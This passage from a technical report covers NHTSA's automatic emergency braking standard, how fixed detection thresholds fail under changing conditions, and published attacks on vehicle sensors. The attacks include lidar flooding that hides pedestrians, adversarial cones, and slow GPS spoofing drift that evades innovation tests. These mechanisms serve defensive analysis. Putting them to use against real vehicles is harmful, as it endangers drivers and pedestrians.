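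The 0.25 g limit on added deceleration applies in both scenarios. Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, wanted a limit of zero because people notice braking of 0.25 g, which could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA replied that weak automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that less than 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash. The limit covers only the peak, so a car that braked at 0.24 g for three seconds would lose 25 km/h and still pass.

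Several carmakers and industry groups opposed the false-activation tests. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors are less prone to these errors. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the scenarios resemble real driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents large carmakers, said that two scenarios don't cover what a designer must do to separate real emergencies from false ones. It thought passing them would add to testing costs without indicating how a car behaves on the road.

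NHTSA largely accepted the last point. It called the tests "by no means comprehensive", but said that being unable to test every situation did not justify having no tests. The tests cover steel plates, which are a known problem for some sensors, and passing between parked cars, which drivers in cities often do. They are meant to stop old faults from returning in new technology. NHTSA added that manufacturers have a strong incentive to prevent false activations, and that it may treat a car with too many of them as defective.

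These scenario tests can catch a large, repeatable fault, but they can't establish a low overall error rate. If a car brakes for half of all steel plates, five runs would expose the fault 97% of the time. A car that passes 20 runs over a plate has an upper bound of 14% on its rate of false braking there. If drivers cross such a plate every 1,000 km, that bound still allows a false activation about every 7,000 km. Showing that plates cause fewer than one false activation per 10 million km would take 30,000 clean runs.

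The tests also leave out many likely causes of false activations. The test conditions exclude rain, fog, overhead structures and driving towards a low sun, partly because these make results hard to repeat. Truck drivers have reported false activations from overpass shadows, according to Land Line. Porsche suggested using the scenarios in a United Nations regulation, which include curves and turns. NHTSA agreed that these were relevant but kept its own two scenarios.

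### Stricter tests for misses than for false activations

FMVSS 127 tests much more thoroughly for misses than for false activations, which it tests at a single speed. A car must stop short of a stationary vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Other tests use vehicles that are moving more slowly or braking, and pedestrian dummies by day and in the dark.

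The car must also avoid contact in every run. NHTSA's consumer rating programme had accepted five successes in seven runs, and many companies wanted the standard to do the same. A car that succeeds in 90% of runs would pass such a test 97% of the time, but it would complete seven runs without a failure only 48% of the time. NHTSA decided that repeated chances were unacceptable for a mature technology under ideal test conditions. Carmakers petitioned for them again, and NHTSA (2024) refused.

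Requiring a car to pass every test is demanding for the carmaker but provides limited evidence about the car. If NHTSA runs 50 tests, a car needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per run to have a 95% chance of passing them all. But 50 passes show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

A manufacturer that struggles with the collision tests can lower its braking threshold, because the standard penalises the extra needless braking in only two situations. Many companies raised a version of this objection. To avoid a collision from a higher speed, a car must decide to brake when the obstacle is farther away and the prediction is less certain, so Volkswagen, Porsche and others expected more false activations.

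NHTSA answered with tests of a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, which avoided every collision with stationary and slower vehicles up to the maximum speeds. In the hardest test, both vehicles travelled at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the front one braked at 0.5 g. The Corolla avoided contact in two of five runs and hit the target at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. NHTSA argued that Toyota had not designed the car for this standard and that manufacturers had years to improve. That is a fair answer to the claim that the tests are impossible to pass, but NHTSA's runs measured how well the Corolla detects real obstacles and provide little evidence of how often it would brake for nothing on ordinary roads.

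In the dark, the cars were further from meeting the standard. NHTSA tested six models from 2023 with pedestrian dummies, and the number that met the requirements depended strongly on the headlights:

| Pedestrian in the dark | High beams | Low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing still | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Walking away along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

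By late 2024, NHTSA could cite rapid progress in a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In that test, 56% of 2024 models avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run, up from 10% of 2023 models. The test did not include darkness or the standard's highest speeds.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

Two years later, on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The announcement does not include failure rates. According to Land Line, the agency fears that under the current deadline manufacturers may be unable to certify, and therefore to sell, some vehicles.

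The extension is still only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a change. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA's own headline uses the word "extends", and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the extension as already decided, but on 1 December CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

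The carmakers want the standard changed as well as delayed. The Alliance sued to block it in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* quotes the Alliance's head, John Bozzella, as welcoming the proposal but warning that without substantial changes, the standard would make cars behave unpredictably and erratically. In a statement quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension an unnecessary delay that endangers road users.

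The preliminary tests support the claim that many cars can't yet meet the standard. They don't show that meeting it would cause more false activations, which is the carmakers' main argument for changing it. NHTSA is asking for data on this question, including the safety risks of unexpected braking.

Such data would be easier to obtain if cars had to record key information whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h, a requirement NHTSA considered for its 2024 rule. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the car was right to brake usually requires camera images, which most current models can't store. NHTSA left the requirement out and noted that during an investigation it can demand whatever data manufacturers already collect.

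Carmakers could answer the question by running two versions of the software silently in the same cars, one as sold today and one tuned to pass the collision tests. Suppose that over 60 million km the current version would have braked needlessly 12 times and the tuned version 30 times. The Clopper-Pearson bounds are 1.2 and 3.2 false activations per 10 million km for the current version, and 3.6 and 6.8 for the tuned version. These ranges don't overlap, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

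NHTSA could then compare the increase with the benefits of the standard, which it expects to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Americans drive roughly 5 trillion km a year, so three more false activations per 10 million km would add about 1.5 million a year. If one in 60 of these injured someone, they would cause about as many injuries as the standard is expected to prevent or lessen.

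## What changed conditions do to a fixed threshold

An emergency-braking system that passes its tests in a dry summer keeps the same threshold in winter. Over the years its camera lens gets scratched, its owner may move to a snowier region, and electric scooters may appear on roads that had none. Some of these changes make the threshold wrong, while others make the system perform worse even though the threshold is still right.

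### Three kinds of change

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines the usual terms for changed conditions. In prior probability shift, the base rate changes, but events and non-events produce the same readings as before. In covariate shift, the mix of readings changes, but each reading implies the same probability of an event. In concept shift, the probability of an event for a given reading changes.

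Changes in weather or sensors seldom fit one definition exactly. On a road with more guardrails, a car may just get more readings of a familiar kind, and the probabilities it assigns to them can stay accurate while false alarms increase. Dirt on the lens changes both the mix of readings and what each one means.

The earlier worked example shows how different the effects can be. Its scores average 0 without the event and 5 with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The event occurs once in 100,000 decisions, and the threshold is 3.42, the score at which the system calculates a 0.1% probability of an event.

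| What changes | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | True probability at a score of 3.42 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 3.42 |
| Event becomes ten times rarer | 0.031% | 5.7% | 0.01% | 3.88 |
| Noise grows from 1 to 1.3 | 0.42% | 11% | 0.015% | 4.06 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.77% | 0.5% | 0.0007% | 4.42 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.0005% | 28% | 13% | 2.42 |
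| A fifth of events are of a new kind, with a mean score of 2 | 0.031% | 23% | 0.1% | 3.41 |

When the event becomes rarer, both error rates stay the same, but the share of activations that are correct falls from 3% to 0.3%. Added noise raises false alarms about 14-fold, and upward drift raises them about 25-fold. Engineers can undo the drift completely by subtracting 1 from every score, but they can't undo the noise, because it lowers the whole ROC curve. Even at the new best threshold of 4.06, the system misses 23% of events.

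A downward drift is easy to mistake for an improvement because false alarms practically disappear from the logs. Meanwhile, the system misses five times as many events as before, and events are so rare that nobody may notice for years. The new kind of event is even harder to detect because it leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. The old threshold also remains almost exactly the best one available, so only a better score or another sensor would help.

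### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a formula can correct the system's probabilities. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give it for any number of classes. For a yes/no event with an old base rate π, a new base rate π′ and a stated probability p, the corrected probability is

p′ = (π′/π) × p / [(π′/π) × p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) × (1 − p)]

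This is the odds correction that Elkan proved, written in terms of probabilities. If the event in the example becomes ten times rarer, a stated probability of 0.1% is corrected to 0.01%. The score at which the system acts then rises from 3.42 to 3.88, where the corrected probability reaches the unchanged threshold of 0.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, during which a classifier's results should change with the frequency of the disease.

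The formula assumes that events and non-events still produce the same readings as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that, under this assumption, detection and false-alarm rates measured earlier remain good estimates. The golf cart's camera check came close to meeting this assumption between day and evening.

Often nobody knows the new base rate. A method by Saerens and colleagues, which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere describe, estimates it from unlabelled data. It starts from the old base rate, corrects all recent probabilities with the formula, and takes their average as the new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate settles.

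This takes a long record when events are rare, because the most informative scores are ones the background almost never produces. In the example, a million decisions include about five events with scores above 5. If the event becomes ten times rarer, a million decisions typically include at most one. At one decision a minute, a million decisions take nearly two years.

A wrong diagnosis can also move the threshold in the wrong direction. If the noise grows to 1.3, scores above 5 become about twelve times as common. An estimate based on those scores would count the extra ones as events, and the system would lower its threshold to below 3 when it should raise it to 4.06. The false-alarm rate would then exceed 1%.

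### Nearly three years underground

Few researchers retest the same model years later, but Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) did so in an old silver mine in Germany for *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. Ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently at each spot, and they trained neural networks to recognise a phone's location from a few seconds of magnetic readings. The networks chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a marker with a walking direction. The markers were about 25 m apart. The researchers measured precision, the share of predictions for a location that are right, averaged over all locations.

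They trained 112 configurations of the network and tested each in three ways:

| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random part of the training recordings | 99% |
| A phone absent from training | 80% |
| A phone and a person absent from training | 53% |

The random test was too easy because consecutive stretches of data overlapped by up to 99.86%, which is the near-copy problem described earlier. Its ranking of the configurations also did little to predict which would do best with a new phone or person.

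After 34 months, the researchers walked part of the mine again with a newer phone and ran the old networks unchanged. One configuration, which had reached 67% with an unfamiliar phone and person in the first campaign, now reached 43% on the 42 classes that were still accessible. Some of that loss may not be real, because the markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions.

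Their criteria for putting a model into service account for the randomness in training. They train the same configuration many times and take the 5% quantile of precision, the value that 95% of the runs exceed. It must be at least five or ten times the chance level, depending on the application. In the later test, the model must also assign fewer than 27.9% of its predictions to places that were no longer accessible, half the share that guessing would produce. The configuration met both criteria. Its 5% quantile of precision was 42%, against a required 24%, and the 95% quantile of its share of predictions for inaccessible places was 19%.

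Another configuration's average precision of 32%, far above the chance level of 1%, would have hidden the fact that 34 of its 77 training runs had collapsed and predicted a single location every time. Platte and colleagues recommend at least 59 runs. For the same mathematical reason, the ranking method for Neyman-Pearson thresholds needs at least 59 scores at 5% limits.

The criteria expose unstable training well, but they measure only how far a model exceeds guessing, so a model could pass with a precision of 24%. In the later test, half the wrong predictions were off by at least four segments, or roughly 100 m, which could send rescuers into the wrong gallery. A designer whose system acts on the prediction should base the required precision on the consequences of an error. The evidence on ageing is also limited, because it comes from two walks by one person.

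Extra sensor data made the models less robust. In a second mine, Platte and colleagues added the phone's tilt and heading to the magnetic readings. This raised precision by one percentage point in the random test but lowered it by 20 points with a new phone and 17 with a new person. With a new person, the added data made results worse in all 144 pairs of configurations. A likely reason is that the networks had learned how particular people held particular phones.

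### Camera-lidar fusion in bad weather

Fusion can fail in a similar way in cars. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested detectors on recorded drives with simulated weather and sensor faults. BEV stands for bird's-eye view, the map-like grid in which many of these detectors merge their sensor data. The benchmark score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages precision over many detection thresholds and object types.

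| Condition | Lidar alone | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night, severest level | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Rain, severest level | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow, second-severest level | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| Cameras lost | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures are for one lidar-only detector, CenterPoint, and one fusion detector, BEVFusion-MIT. Fusion helps on clean data and at night, barely helps in the heaviest rain, and does worse than lidar alone in heavy snow.

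Camera-lidar detectors are most vulnerable to losing the lidar. Without it, seven detectors that scored 67 to 71 on clean data fell to about zero, although their cameras still worked and a detector trained on cameras alone scored 32.6. On its own, blanking random sensors during training, the remedy described earlier, raised BEVFusion-MIT's score without lidar to only 12.1 and cut its score on clean data to 56.1. Zhang, Wang and Zuo got better results by first training a separate camera pathway and then teaching the network when to rely on it. Three detectors trained this way scored 33 to 35 without lidar and slightly better than before on clean data.

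Real weather can also make a helpful sensor harmful. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used recordings from real rain, fog and snow to study the effect of adding a camera to two detectors that combine lidar and radar. The camera raised the first detector's score from 77.0 to 81.5 when the images were clear, but when they were completely obscured, it lowered that detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the second's from 38.8 to 25.4.

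Their remedy estimates how reliable each part of the image is and suppresses the unreliable parts. It brought the two scores with obscured images back to 59.0 and 38.4 and kept most of the gain with clear images. The network needed labelled examples of clear and obscured images to learn this. When it learned reliability from detection errors alone, the first detector's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

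Good results on clean data don't reliably predict robustness. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors under 16 kinds of simulated fault. The detector with the highest clean score kept 62% of it on average, while one with a slightly lower clean score kept 67%. In fog, the detectors held up at visibilities of 300 m and 150 m but deteriorated sharply at 50 m, so designers can't extrapolate from light fog to thick fog. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) covers a related task, labelling every part of a 3D scene, and reports losses of 5 to 16 points when a sensor fails or its alignment drifts.

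These benchmarks can still hide the damage at a fixed threshold, because average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its detections. If fog lowered every score by the same amount, the benchmark result would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold would miss more objects. In three scenes from *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), one detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 found 1 of 15 cars in snow, 5 of 19 in rain and 4 of 10 in fog. Adding small modules that correct the sensor features raised these counts to 8, 16 and 10 without extra false alarms. The scenes are illustrations and don't measure the average miss rate. To measure it for a particular system, a designer has to run the benchmark data through that system at its actual threshold.

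### Noticing that something has changed

A two-sample test compares recent scores with scores from the time when engineers set the threshold. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, computes the share of scores below each value in both samples and takes the largest difference. With n scores in each sample and no real change, this difference exceeds

1.36 × √(2/n)

only about 5% of the time. In the worked example, a rise of 1 in all scores produces a difference of 0.38, which is above the limit with just 26 scores per sample. The growth in noise produces a difference of 0.063, which takes about 930. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the difference is below 0.00001, and the test would need tens of billions of scores. The new kind of event is equally invisible.

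With large samples, the test reacts to changes that don't matter. Ten million scores per sample are enough to detect a drift of 0.0015, which would raise false alarms by less than 1%. Counting scores in the upper part of the range is more useful, because false alarms come from there. In the example, about 11 of 500 scores are normally above 2, but about 31 are above it after the noise grows. These calculations assume independent scores, so engineers should space the readings out or compare whole days.

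### Reweighting, recalibrating and abstaining

Once a team knows what has changed, it can sometimes reuse its old data by reweighting it. Each recording's weight is the share of driving time its conditions make up now, divided by their share of the old data. Suppose 1% of the old recordings show snow, and the cars are going to a region where snow is on the ground 30% of the time. Each snowy recording then gets a weight of 30, and each of the others gets about 0.71.

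Reweighting makes the result less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is only about 1,050, because the result now depends heavily on 100 snowy recordings. Reweighting also assumes that snow in the new region looks like snow in the old one, and it can't account for conditions that the old data lack.

Recalibration uses new data to refit the relationship between scores and probabilities. When events are rare, nearly all recent scores come from occasions when no event occurred, so engineers can estimate the new distribution of background scores without labelling any data. This is enough to correct a uniform drift. Engineers need labelled events to find out whether events also look different, but only about ten events occur in a million decisions.

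The system can also abstain and use a fallback action when its inputs look unfamiliar, but a real emergency looks unfamiliar too. If the system in the example abstained on scores higher than 99.9% of background scores, it would abstain on everything above 3.09 and never act, because its threshold is 3.42. A designer should therefore judge familiarity by measures that aren't evidence for the event, such as image brightness or dirt on the lens. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an attacker can also manipulate such uncertainty signals.

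### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate without assuming a shape for the score distribution. To limit false alarms to a rate α, the designer sorts n scores recorded when no event occurred and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If the next such score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

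For the example's false-alarm rate of 0.031%, the designer needs at least 3,200 scores. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. The ranking method of Tong and colleagues is stricter because it limits the chance of this.

The conformal guarantee fails when conditions change, because a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. After the increase in noise, a conformal threshold of 3.42 would give a false-alarm rate of 0.42%, about 14 times the guaranteed limit. Under covariate shift, reweighting the old scores can restore the guarantee, but only if the weights are correct.

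### Thresholds that adapt

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Selective Sensor Acquisition for Multimodal Place Recognition* (Edwards, Fischer and Milford, 2026) does this for software that recognises places along a road. One camera runs all the time, and if the match is too uncertain, a gate switches on a second sensor, such as a thermal camera.

Typical uncertainty scores differ between routes and sensors, and even along a single route, so a system with a fixed gate threshold would use the second sensor often on one route and seldom on another. Edwards and colleagues give this as their reason for using an adaptive threshold, but they don't report results for a fixed one, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

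In their method, the operator chooses the share of decisions, D\*, for which the gate should switch on the second sensor. The software sets the threshold so that a share α of the last 400 uncertainty scores exceeds it. After each decision, it updates α:

new α = α + 0.005 × (D\* − m)

Here m is 1 if the gate used the second sensor and 0 if it didn't. In tests with 20 pairs of sensors, the share of decisions that used the second sensor was within one percentage point of the requested 10%, 25% or 50%. With the second sensor on for a quarter of the decisions, the system achieved 55% of the improvement that constant use would bring.

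The update rule, which Edwards and colleagues adapted from a conformal method by Gibbs and Candès, controls the share for a simple reason. Adding up the corrections over Q decisions gives

actual share − D\* = (first α − last α) / (0.005 × Q)

Since α stays roughly between 0 and 1, the difference shrinks as Q grows. With a target of 25%, it is at most about 1.5 percentage points after 10,000 decisions. This holds for any sequence of scores, whether or not the decisions are right.

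That is both attractive and dangerous in an emergency system. Suppose the worked example's threshold adapts until the system again acts about 32 times in 100,000 decisions. The table gives the average cost per event, which was 88 units before any change and would be 1,000 if the system never acted.

| What changes | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise grows from 1 to 1.3 | 537 | 366 | 324 |
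| All scores rise by 1 | 779 | 88 | 88 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 282 | 88 | 88 |
| Event becomes ten times rarer | 369 | 377 | 184 |
| Event becomes 100 times commoner | 57 | 679 | 12 |

The adaptive threshold handles drift perfectly and noise fairly well, but it doesn't help when the event becomes rarer. When the danger really increases, as it does in the days after a large earthquake, the system treats the extra activations as a fault and raises its threshold to 5.46, although the best threshold would be 2.5. It then misses 68% of events, and the average loss per event is twelve times what it is with the fixed threshold.

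Many car radars set a local threshold from the echoes around each point to keep the false-alarm rate constant. A truck's strong echo can raise that threshold enough to hide a motorcycle beside it.

A designer can avoid much of this harm by adapting the threshold to the median and typical spread of the scores instead of the number of activations. Even if one decision in 1,000 involves an event, these hardly change, so the threshold stays near 3.42. Drift and general noise do change them, and the threshold adjusts. However, this method doesn't correct well for a fault that affects only a few readings. A street lamp that causes high scores 1% of the time barely moves the median but could cause hundreds of false alarms.

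Too large an adaptation step can also leave the system inactive. Edwards and colleagues' step of 0.005 suits a gate that opens for a quarter of all decisions. In the example system, where α starts at 0.03%, that step would push α below zero after a single activation. If the software never acts while α is negative, the system would stay inactive for about 2,900 decisions, or two days at one decision a minute. It would need a far smaller step, and would adapt correspondingly slowly.

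Whatever the method, the designer can cap how far the threshold may rise. With a cap of 4.1, the example system would miss 18% of events during the surge instead of 68%. But if all scores rose by 1, the capped system would raise about three times as many false alarms as it did originally.

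## When someone deceives the sensors

An attacker who knows a system's trigger rule can deliberately produce readings that cross the threshold or stay just short of it. Weather and wear also change readings, but independently of the rule.

Spoofing of satellite navigation is already common. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues cite an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships' systems in Russia from 2016 onwards. For most other sensors, the evidence comes from experiments. Mohammad Al Faruque of the University of California told pv magazine in 2026 that magnetic fields can disturb the sensors in solar inverters from outside, but knew of no reported cases.

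### Why a low error rate gives no assurance

In the earlier worked example, a threshold of 3.42 gives one false alarm in about 3,200 occasions without an event. An attacker with a copy of the system can feed it recorded scenes until one sets it off, then recreate that scene for the real system. Finding such a scene takes about 3,200 tries on average. If the recreation is exact, the system acts every time. A test fleet's 30 million km without a false activation is no evidence against this, because the attacker chooses the scene, whereas the fleet met each scene only as often as it occurs on the road.

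The golf cart's camera check missed almost none of the labelled obstacles, but it relies on edges, so an attacker trying to cause a miss would choose an obstacle with few edges.

Attackers may want to cause a false activation, cause a miss, or pull an estimate slowly away from the truth. A persistence requirement affects each aim differently. It makes a false activation harder because the false object has to last, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) identify as a major obstacle for attackers in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles. But a rule that tolerates missed detections, so that the system can cope with rain, also tolerates some of the attacker's failures. If a false object appears in 90% of readings, independently each time, it meets a requirement for five detections in a row only 59% of the time, but meets a 3-of-5 rule 99% of the time.

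A persistence requirement helps an attacker who wants the system to miss something. If a rule needs three detections in a row, hiding an obstacle in half the readings can greatly delay the system's response. Slow drift easily passes a persistence requirement because no single reading looks wrong.

### How many sensors an attacker has to fool

If a system acts when at least k of its n sensors report an event, an attacker can trigger a false action by making k sensors report an event that isn't happening, or hide a real event by keeping n − k + 1 sensors from reporting it. The common argument for sensor fusion, that an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once, is therefore true of at most one of these two errors.

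| Rule for three sensors | Sensors to fool for a false activation | Sensors to fool for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| OR | 1 | 3 |

With learned fusion, there is no fixed number of sensors that an attacker must fool. If a network depends mainly on one sensor, fooling that sensor may be enough. The camera-radar systems that Zhou and colleagues tested had this kind of dependence.

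Fusion software can also ignore a disagreement between inputs that would have exposed the attack. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes an experiment with a phone that combined satellite positions with Wi-Fi, mobile-network and Bluetooth data. When the researchers spoofed the satellite signals, the phone reported a position near the false one, although the network-based position was different.

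Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 published attacks on object detection or positioning had been tried against sensor fusion. They still concluded that fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, because a camera may detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data.

### Fooling the camera and lidar together

A single physical object can deceive a camera and a lidar at the same time. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed shapes for ordinary-looking objects, such as a slightly worn traffic cone, so that fusion software failed to detect them. Across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes, the attack succeeded more than 91% of the time, assuming the attacker had complete knowledge of the fusion software. Objects designed to fool one fusion algorithm also fooled others about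 75% of the time.

In a simulator, a car crashed in all 100 runs with an object designed to go undetected by its camera and lidar, and in none with a normal cone. The physical evidence is weaker. A lidar on a real car missed the object in 107 of 108 frames, but the test with both sensors used a miniature scene, where the object escaped detection at 85–90% of 20 positions. A separate braking system with its own radar would give such a car another chance to stop, since radar may detect a shape that the camera and lidar miss.

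The opposite attack creates an object that isn't there. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the perception model accepted them in 85.5% of attempts. Because Khan edited the data directly instead of deceiving physical sensors, the experiment shows how the software responds to matching false data, but not how often anyone could produce such data on a moving car.

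### Lidar attacks on a car at 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a real car from the roadside, flooding its lidar with false pulses to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. They tested two recent lidars. One uses pulse fingerprinting, which means it sends pulses in pairs and accepts only echoes with the right interval between them. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian. The figures under attack are for 60 km/h.

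| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar, no attack | First lidar, attack | Fingerprinted lidar, no attack | Fingerprinted lidar, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, plus the distance it covers before braking starts. The attack on the first lidar therefore hid the pedestrian until it was almost too late to stop. The results for the fingerprinted lidar are less clear. The attack worked at long range, but at 20–30 m the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack.

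Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by self-driving software, at lower speeds. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when attacked. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued. It detected objects by lidar alone, so these tests don't show whether a camera or radar would have prevented the errors.

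Current lidars resist attacks that add false objects better than attacks that hide real ones. To place a false object precisely, an attacker has to know where the lidar is scanning, and many newer models prevent this by varying the timing of their pulses. Flooding doesn't require that precision. On two fingerprinted models, an older flooding attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, but the new one removed 96% and 100%. A third fingerprinted model failed even against the older attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) also concludes that existing protections can't reliably keep pedestrians visible, but it bases this on earlier experiments.

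### Innovation tests and slow drift

Positioning systems often use a Kalman filter, like the golf cart's object tracker. The difference between a reading and the filter's prediction is the innovation. An innovation test rejects readings that are too far from the prediction. For a single quantity, it computes

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

where z is the reading, x the prediction, and P and R the variances of their errors. A common limit is 3.841, which honest readings exceed 5% of the time.

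Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the satellite reading has one of 0.4 m. Then P + R = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the filter rejects readings more than 0.98 m from the prediction. A false position that jumps 5 m has a χ² of 100, so the filter rejects it.

Suppose the attacker moves the false position sideways by only 5 cm per reading, and the filter has no other source of position. The filter corrects its estimate by P / (P + R), or 36%, of each innovation, so the estimate follows the false position. The average innovation settles at 0.05 / 0.36 = 0.14 m, and the test rejects about 6% of readings instead of 5%. After 60 readings, the estimate is about 2.9 m off, most of the width of a traffic lane. The test misses the drift because each prediction is based on earlier false readings.

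At a 5% false-alarm rate, averaging the innovations over those 60 readings would detect the drift in only a little over half of such attacks. A position from an independent sensor with a 10 cm error would reveal the 2.9 m offset immediately.

Many detectors instead compare satellite positions with the vehicle's measured motion. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its threshold at the largest difference observed in normal driving. Compared with a lower threshold, this reduces false alarms but lets an attacker introduce any error up to that size without being detected. The paper describes its choice as a way to reduce missed attacks, but a lower threshold would miss fewer.

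In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) showed experimentally that an attacker with information about a vehicle's motion could inject false GPS positions that matched that motion and did not set off an IMU-based spoofing detector.

### When the filter rejects the honest sensor

Adding lidar positioning usually limits how far an attacker can shift the vehicle's position estimate. Shen and colleagues tested the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, on recorded drives. Of the strongest attacks they could compute, 71% shifted the estimate by less than 50 cm, and it would take a shift of more than 90 cm for the vehicle to leave the road.

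But a few attacks shifted it by more than 2 m. They succeeded when sensor noise and other errors had increased the uncertainty of the filter's estimate, so the filter gave the satellite readings more weight. Once the estimate had moved far enough, the innovation test began to reject the lidar readings. In the example above, if the estimate is 1.5 m off and the lidar's standard deviation is 0.1 m, an accurate lidar reading has a χ² of 1.5² / (0.09 + 0.01) = 22.5, so the filter discards the only reading that could correct the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

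An attacker who waits for such moments does much better. On six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes shifted the estimate far enough to put the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3% of the time. These rates are optimistic because they come from the most successful attack settings, just as a threshold looks better when tested on the data used to choose it. With settings chosen by a separate profiling method, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

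Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that fusion is more vulnerable while a car accelerates or cruises at high speed. Attacks that exploited this raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82% for forcing the car off the road, and from 45.5% to 73.5% for forcing it into the oncoming lane. The lower figures are for the method of Shen and colleagues, which had done far better in its original tests, so success rates depend on the test conditions. *The Ghost Navigator* also reports trials on real vehicles.

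Lidar positioning can also be spoofed. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents what it calls the first practical attack of this kind on self-driving vehicles.

### Authenticating the signal

Authentication checks where a signal came from, not whether its content is plausible. Shen and colleagues attribute the long-standing weakness of civilian GPS to its lack of authentication. Europe's Galileo satellites now add cryptographic signatures to their navigation data. These signatures stop an attacker from inventing valid data, but not necessarily from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it with a delay.

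A lidar can authenticate its own light. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose sending pairs of pulses with a random interval Δt and a random ratio of strengths r. The receiver accepts a returning pair, with measured values Δt′ and r′, only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are preset tolerances. Distance and a dark target weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey.

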